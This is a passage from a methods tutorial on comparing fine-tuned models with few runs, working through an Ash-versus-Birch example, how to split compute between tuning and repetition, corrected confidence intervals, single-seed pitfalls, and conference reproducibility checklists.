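If both models had used a learning rate of 0.00002, Birch would have led by 4.0 points on validation data. When each uses its own best rate, the lead is 0.5 points. Pant and colleagues trained their three models with one shared recipe, which takes less compute, but the ranking then depends partly on which model the recipe suits.

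### Dividing the runs between tuning and repetition

Repeated runs that share data bring diminishing returns, even when each has its own split. Eve and colleagues quote an approximation in which the correlation between two such runs equals the share of the data used for testing, here 200/1,000 = 0.2. If *s* is the observed spread of the differences between the models over *K* pairs of runs, the standard error of the average difference is then

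$$s\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}.$$

The second term, 200/800 = 0.25, doesn't shrink as *K* grows. Before the experiment the shop can only guess *s*. With a guess of 2.2 points, its options are:

| Final runs per model | Runs left for tuning | 95% interval for the difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | ±4.1 |
| 10 | 20 | ±2.9 |
| 15 | 10 | ±2.7 |
| 20 | 0 | ±2.5 |

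A different guess would rescale the last column without changing the pattern. Going from five runs to ten helps a lot, but going from ten to 20 barely helps and leaves no budget for tuning. The shop therefore spends half its budget on these runs and half on tuning.

The approximation is probably cautious. For 20 splits, it implies that repetition reduces noise about as much as a test set four times larger would. Eve and colleagues measured gains of up to 11 times on real data, although their measure covers only the noise from finite test sets.

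### The final table

| Division | Ash, test | Birch, test | Ash, outside | Birch, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 73.2 | 78.4 |
| 2 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 68.4 | 75.6 |
| 3 | 80.5 | 85.0 | 76.0 | 79.2 |
| 4 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 64.8 | 74.8 |
| 5 | 81.0 | 84.0 | 71.6 | 77.0 |
| 6 | 83.5 | 88.5 | 74.4 | 80.2 |
| 7 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 66.2 | 72.6 |
| 8 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 70.8 | 78.8 |
| 9 | 82.0 | 86.0 | 75.4 | 76.4 |
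| 10 | 85.5 | 86.5 | 69.2 | 77.0 |
| **Mean** | **84.0** | **86.0** | **71.0** | **77.0** |
| **Standard deviation** | **2.3** | **2.3** | **3.8** | **2.3** |

Average training accuracy was 98.9% for Ash and 99.2% for Birch. Average validation accuracy was 86.4% and 88.1%, about two points above the test scores, because the same 200 messages were used to choose both the learning rate and the checkpoint. None of the 20 final runs failed, but with only ten runs per model, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% (at 95% confidence).

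On the first shop's messages, Birch leads by 2.0 points on average and scores higher in eight of the ten pairs. An ordinary paired interval, which treats the ten differences as independent, runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points and would make the lead significant. Correcting for shared data widens the interval to −1.0 to 5.0 points, which includes zero, so the lead is not significant. This is not evidence that the models are equally good, because the experiment could reliably detect only true leads of about five points or more.

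On the second shop's messages, Birch leads by 6.0 points and wins all ten pairs. The same 500 messages score every run, so the interval also has to allow for the choice of messages. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of them. That adds a standard error of about 2.0 points, and the combined interval runs from about 1 to 11. The results allow this statement:

> Birch and Ash were each trained on 800 messages from the first shop, with five learning rates tried per model. In ten paired runs, Birch was more accurate than Ash on messages from the second shop (77.0% against 71.0%, 95% interval for the difference about 1 to 11 points). On new messages from the first shop, Birch's 2.0-point lead was not statistically clear (95% interval −1 to 5 points).

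The results do not support the claim that Birch generalises better, since the experiment covers one task and one outside shop. They also do not show that the lead reaches the shop's two-point threshold, although that looks likely for the second shop.

### The same question with six runs

With six runs, the shop can't both tune and repeat. Suppose it trains each model three times at 0.00002, a common rate for models of this type, on the first three divisions:

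| Division | Ash, test | Birch, test | Ash, outside | Birch, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 78.4 |
| 2 | 82.5 | 85.5 | 65.2 | 75.6 |
| 3 | 78.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 79.2 |

Birch now leads by 5.8 points on the ordinary test. In the larger experiment, it led by 2.0 points on the same three divisions, so the other 3.8 points come from giving Ash an unsuitable learning rate. The six runs alone are not enough to detect this, and the corrected interval, −2.3 to 13.9 points, doesn't account for it because it applies only to runs at this learning rate.

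The shop can now make a claim about a training recipe: "At a learning rate of 0.00002, Birch scored higher than Ash on messages from the second shop in all three paired runs, by 9.1 points on average." It can't say that Birch would still win after tuning, or which model is better on the shop's own messages.

The shop could instead use the six runs to try three learning rates for each pretrained model, keep the fine-tuned model with the best validation score from each, and compare those two on a single test set with McNemar's test. The result would help it decide which of the two to install, but would be little help in choosing a pretrained model next year, when it has new data.

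### When only one run is affordable

A single run can make a model look better or worse than it is. In *Three-Phase Transformer*, Abu Ayyash (2026) tested a new architecture by training small language models from scratch, not by fine-tuning. The headline result for a model with 5.5 million weights was a perplexity of 13.90, from seed 42. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. Across that run and four more with other seeds, the average was 13.85, and seed 42 was the worst. Only the starting weights varied, since the data seed stayed the same.

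With a larger model, the same seed gave a misleading result about a design choice. Abu Ayyash compared versions that divide the model's internal signals into three groups or leave them as one. With seed 42, the three-group version was ahead at all 30 evaluations and finished 0.10 better. The one-group version won with each of two further seeds and was 0.08 better on average over all three, with a standard error of 0.09, so there was no clear winner. Evaluating the same two runs 30 times did not show how much the result would vary with the seed.

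A single run can support some claims. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, one seed is enough for a measured speed-up if the timing covers repeated batches, but not for a two-point accuracy gain or a claim that a method is stable. A researcher with one run of each method can also compare the two trained models, as long as they report a confidence interval over test items and state that the result doesn't extend to the methods.

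If there is enough compute for a few extra runs, it helps to repeat at least one configuration and publish the spread. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* runs one configuration with three seeds to estimate the noise in its tables comparing design choices, which contain single runs. It treats differences below about one point on a dataset as ties, but that threshold is too low. The standard deviation averaged 28% of a dataset's mean score, so a dataset with a mean of 10 points would typically have a standard deviation of about 2.8. Repeating both sides of the most important comparison would be more useful, because the spread of one method is weak evidence about the spread of the other.

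### Why borrowed estimates of variation are weak

The spread reported in another paper is not a reliable threshold for deciding whether a difference is real, because the spread can differ greatly even for a single model, as it did for RoBERTa-large on the two versions of RTE. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fine-tuned five models to read fields from images of cheques, with three seeds and a new split for each. Models with fewer than a billion weights were noticeably more sensitive to the seed than those with two billion or more. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026), which studies neural networks that estimate their own uncertainty, warns that the spread can also jump at particular training-set sizes, so adding data can make a single run less reliable.

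The baseline model in the main comparison had only one run, so Abu Ayyash assumed that its results vary as much as the new architecture's. The new architecture had a standard deviation of 0.0023 bits per byte over three seeds, and the gap to the baseline was 0.0293. Under that assumption, the gap is about nine times the noise in the comparison. If the baseline varies twice as much, the gap is still about six times the noise. The assumption is therefore fairly safe, unless the baseline run failed or used an unsuitable learning rate. A gap of two or three times an assumed spread would be much weaker evidence.

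Estimating the noise from unrepeated runs is also unreliable. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tested 16 combinations of changes to small language models. The researchers first ran each combination once and, assuming that most changes did nothing, estimated the standard error of an effect at 0.0102 nats. Repeated runs then gave a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.0036 nats, which implies a standard error of 0.0018 nats for the same effects. The first estimate was nearly six times too high and would have hidden real improvements.

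A pilot experiment is the better source for estimating the variance, but it needs enough runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a recommendation of at least 20, which would use half of the shop's budget.

### What a reader needs, and what conferences ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Under its 2026 guidelines, authors should state the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing", such as the train/test split or the initialisation, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They may answer "no" on the checklist if they justify it, for example because repeated runs would take too much compute.

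For language-processing conferences, ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist* is more specific about seeds. Authors should state whether a result is from "a single run, the max across N random seeds, the average" or something else. They should also describe how they selected the model, including any early stopping, and report the validation score of the model they tested. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers, which lets readers check the answers.

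The table lists what a reader needs in order to judge a small-data comparison, with the shop's answers:

| Item | In the worked example | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds and what they control | ten, the same for both models; output layer, data order, dropout | sources of variation behind error bars | suggests several seeds for error bars |
| Number of runs | 20 for tuning, 20 final | no explicit request | single run, maximum or average |
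| Failed runs | three of 20 in tuning, none of 20 final | their computing cost | results of the whole search |
| Every score | all 40 runs | no | summary statistics |
| Monitored quantity, patience, evaluation interval, checkpoint scored | validation accuracy; no early stopping; every 50 steps; best checkpoint | training details in general | method of model selection |
| Tuning budget | five rates, two seeds, for each model | how authors chose the settings | search method and results |
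| Split procedure | 200 fixed for validation; ten random 800/200 divisions | data splits | size of each split |
| Training, validation, test and outside scores | all four | no explicit request | validation and test |

The *Reproducibility Checklist* for NAACL 2021, a language-processing conference, was stricter than the current checklists in calling for the exact number of training and evaluation runs. Neither current checklist covers how many final runs failed, which matters a great deal when a method fails one time in five.

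Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, objects to the statistical rules added to later versions of the NeurIPS checklist. He finds the question in the 2021 version reasonable. It asked only for error bars, for example "with respect to the random seed after running experiments multiple times". His argument is strongest for large benchmarks with stable training and weakest for small datasets, where two runs can differ by ten points.

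### Publishing every score

*Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, to change its preference between two ways of phrasing a sentence. It lists its five seeds and the result for each. Training meant to strengthen the preference moved it by between 0.66 and 0.84, while the control training moved it by between −0.02 and 0.06. The ranges are far enough apart that a reader can see the effect without a statistical test.

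Full disclosure also lets readers catch mistakes. Santillana (2026), in *VectraYX-Nano*, trained a 42-million-weight Spanish cybersecurity model from scratch, again not a case of fine-tuning, and printed the results of all four seeds. The models began their training on film subtitles, on web text or on a mixture, and a human evaluator judged their conversation:

| Seed | Subtitles | Web text | Mixture |
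|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 13 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 23 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Mean | 0.775 | 0.700 | 0.675 |

The paper states that subtitles beat web text and web text beat the mixture at every seed. The averages are in that order, but no single seed is. Subtitles and web text tie at two seeds, and the mixture beats web text at the other two. The paper also describes a test of 314 prompts, but its scores include 0.800 and 0.700, which no number of correct answers out of 314 gives exactly. They look more like results from ten prompts, where one answer moves the score by 0.1.
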